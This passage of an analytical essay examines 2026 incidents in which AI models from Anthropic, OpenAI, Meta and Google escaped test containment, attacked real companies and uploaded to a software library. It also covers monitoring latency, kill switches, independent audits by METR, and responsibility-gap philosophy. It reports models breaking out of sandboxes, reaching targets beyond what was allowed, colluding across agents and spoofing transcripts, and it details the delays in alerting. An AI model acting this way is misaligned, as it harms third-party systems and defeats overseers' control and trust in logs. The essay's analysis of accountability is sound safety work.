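Connection errors are a common hazard of computer networks. In April, Anthropic had begun a company-wide security effort that included blocking outgoing traffic from its own computing clusters by default. It acknowledges that this work missed evaluations, especially those run by other companies. Anthropic therefore knew of the precaution and was able to take it, having already done so elsewhere. Under Hand's formula, it would be hard to argue that checking the connections of an exercise designed to elicit attacks was too burdensome.

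Anthropic also knew about milder forms of both behaviours and had described them in its system cards, the documents it publishes about its models. Knowing that a model can be reckless is a reason to rely less on its judgement and more on the sandbox. The company now says it had largely relied on a single layer of defence.

Anthropic's decision about how to train Mythos 5 is harder to judge. The company had made two versions. The first included some early exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a task was impossible, and the second left them out. The second scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, and there was weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy. Anthropic released the second version and now calls leaving out the exercises a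 mistake "stemming from imperfect information".

Given the evidence at the time, this was a defensible product decision, provided that nobody relied on the model's restraint for safety. In a later experiment, training with a broader set of such exercises reduced the average score for biased reasoning from 4.1 to 2.8 on a ten-point scale. That result does not show how much the few early exercises would have helped, or that the first version would have left the software library alone.

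### OpenAI's pause, and the cases at Meta and Google

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) also distinguishes Anthropic's models, which left through an open connection, from OpenAI's, which broke out in July. The scale differed too, as each of Anthropic's runs involved a single copy of Claude. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, its models bypassed controls meant to isolate them, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) describes another failure, on 20 September. An agent training on a search task was supposed to use a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filtering and reached a public chatbot.

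OpenAI's safety case for this training assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, but the second seems to have held. According to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, the monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and reviewers received it three minutes later. Because OpenAI had written down its assumptions, it was easy to see which one had failed.

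OpenAI stopped the run and then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. Cruise, by contrast, had kept its cars on the road after a much worse event. But OpenAI had already paused some training in August after the Hugging Face incident, and had resumed it with a gap in the filter. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company also disclosed six other incidents on 16 September. By then, OpenAI should have foreseen that another escape was possible.

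The measures it described in November, in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, respond fairly directly to these failures:

- Frontier training runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models keep testing the containment.
- If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).
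- A central system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) had reported that the company's kill switch failed in September.
- OpenAI monitors all internal uses that involve tools (EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026)).

The 35 seconds matter less than the time it takes to notice a problem and decide what to do. In September, up to 18 minutes passed before a reviewer received the alarm. Fortune (2026) reported that under the rules OpenAI announced in August, an alert could take 30 minutes, and staff then had another 30 to rule out a false alarm before they had to pause the run. A fast switch is of little use after an hour's delay, so the automatic stop is probably the more important change.

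Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported the Meta case in August 2026, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. An investigator comparing their fault with Anthropic's or OpenAI's would need to establish whether each model used an open connection or broke out of its test environment, and what information its prompt contained about the targets. Any company that runs such tests now has ample notice that a model may attack any system it can reach.

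### Who checked the companies' accounts

Anthropic investigated its own models, and Irregular began a separate inquiry. Like Cruise, Anthropic had a stake in the findings, although it published several embarrassing ones. It released the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check what that model did and wrote, but they would need access to the model to check the readings of its internal activity. The other transcripts remain private to protect the victims.

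Anthropic also signed an agreement, initially for eight weeks, with METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. How much the public learns will depend on what METR can publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covered a different subject, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but made no redactions.

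METR had already investigated the Hugging Face incident during six unpaid days at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a safety case should include investigations of such incidents. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports METR's findings that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that 700 took part in the attack. It also reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. Investigators therefore need records the agents cannot alter, such as network logs, as well as the transcripts.

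### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody may be responsible for what a learning machine does. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they have enough control over it, which requires them to know what it will do and to be able to change this.
2. The maker of an ordinary machine fixes its behaviour in advance, and an operator who uses it as intended takes over responsibility for the results.
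3. A learning machine acquires rules from experience that nobody wrote, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict its behaviour, even in principle.
4. They therefore lack the necessary control, and it would be unjust to hold them responsible.

Society must either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept that some harm will have no responsible author.

The argument fits Claude imperfectly, because Claude's training ended before the tests and its network did not change during them. But its third step does not depend entirely on learning during use. Nobody at Anthropic predicted the upload to the software library, and in the reruns a model's earlier actions could weaken the effect of an instruction within three turns.

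The unpredictability of a model's behavior is a weak argument for its developer's innocence, because responsibility does not require anyone to foresee the exact act. The owner of a dog that bites can keep it on a lead without knowing whom it would bite next. Anthropic could not have predicted which company Opus 4.7 would attack, but it could have predicted that a persistent model, told to break into something and connected to the internet, might break into the wrong target. Smart and colleagues argue that this kind of unpredictability creates a duty to test more and to warn people.

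Deborah Johnson, in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), replies that a responsibility gap would result from how people choose to assign responsibility, not from the technology's complexity. On this view, the people who trained and deployed the model are responsible because they chose to use a machine whose behaviour they could not fully predict, and chose where to use it. Developers can also avoid the gap by keeping a machine in a sealed environment until they understand it better, although Matthias treats giving up learning machines as the only way.

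Holding someone responsible can include demanding an explanation and correcting their behaviour, and Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) argues that people can direct some of these practices at machines. Anthropic did something similar when it questioned its models. The internal research model's answers included at least a partial admission that its reasoning had been biased. But the models' answers changed with the wording of the question, so the exercise was more useful for diagnosis than for holding anyone to account.

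These replies leave a smaller gap, because a developer might test thoroughly, contain its model well and still cause harm that no reasonable person would have anticipated. Strict liability could compensate the victim, but nobody would deserve blame. The same can happen with ordinary machines. These incidents were different because several inexpensive precautions were missing.

### Can the model's own judgement be at fault?

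The model's judgement was one cause. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 and other models the original transcript up to the point where Mythos 5 committed to the upload. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 always declined to proceed on the next turn, while Mythos 5 declined about 23 per cent of the time. The test covers only one turn, and the other models were continuing actions they had not chosen. Even so, it suggests that a different model in the same faulty environment might not have published the package.

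To be at fault, and not just a cause, someone must have been able to recognise a reason to act differently and respond to it, and it must make sense to demand that they answer for not doing so. The models met part of this standard. Opus 4.7 usually left the real company alone when a notice forbade access, and it stopped completely when the operator prohibited access. But the models responded unreliably, and they have nothing with which to compensate a victim. Retraining a model repairs it, but there is little evidence that it would also be a deserved punishment.

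For now, it makes more sense to treat a model's bad judgement as a defect, for which people may be at fault. That should change if future models respond to reasons consistently and have interests of their own. Even then, blaming the model would not excuse its developer, just as the operator's fault in Tempe did not excuse Uber.

### What "misaligned" adds, and what it can hide

Developers call a model's behaviour misaligned when it departs from what they intended or from what its users and the public could accept. Investigators who treat a break-in as misalignment, rather than just a misconfiguration that ends when someone closes the connection, have reason to examine the model's training. The same tendency may also appear elsewhere. For example, Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary of its sandbox in about 59 per cent of runs in simulated programming and data tasks that had nothing to do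 with security.

But calling the model "misaligned" can hide the role people played. Anthropic told the model to attack, misinformed it about its surroundings, set no limits on its targets and, in one case, gave it a broken exit, so it would be unfair to attribute all the resulting behaviour to the model's character. The judgement also depends on a standard that the developer wrote and usually applies itself. Anthropic has a reason to play down misalignment in its own products, but also a reason to emphasise the general danger, because it uses these incidents to support its call for a coordinated slowdown in AI development.

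In July, Anthropic said it would approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", in keeping with the practice of blameless reviews. This practice encourages engineers to speak openly, and it kept the company from blaming Irregular. It also means the published account describes the choice between the two versions of Mythos 5 in detail but omits who made it and whether that person knew the model would run in an environment with only one layer of defence.
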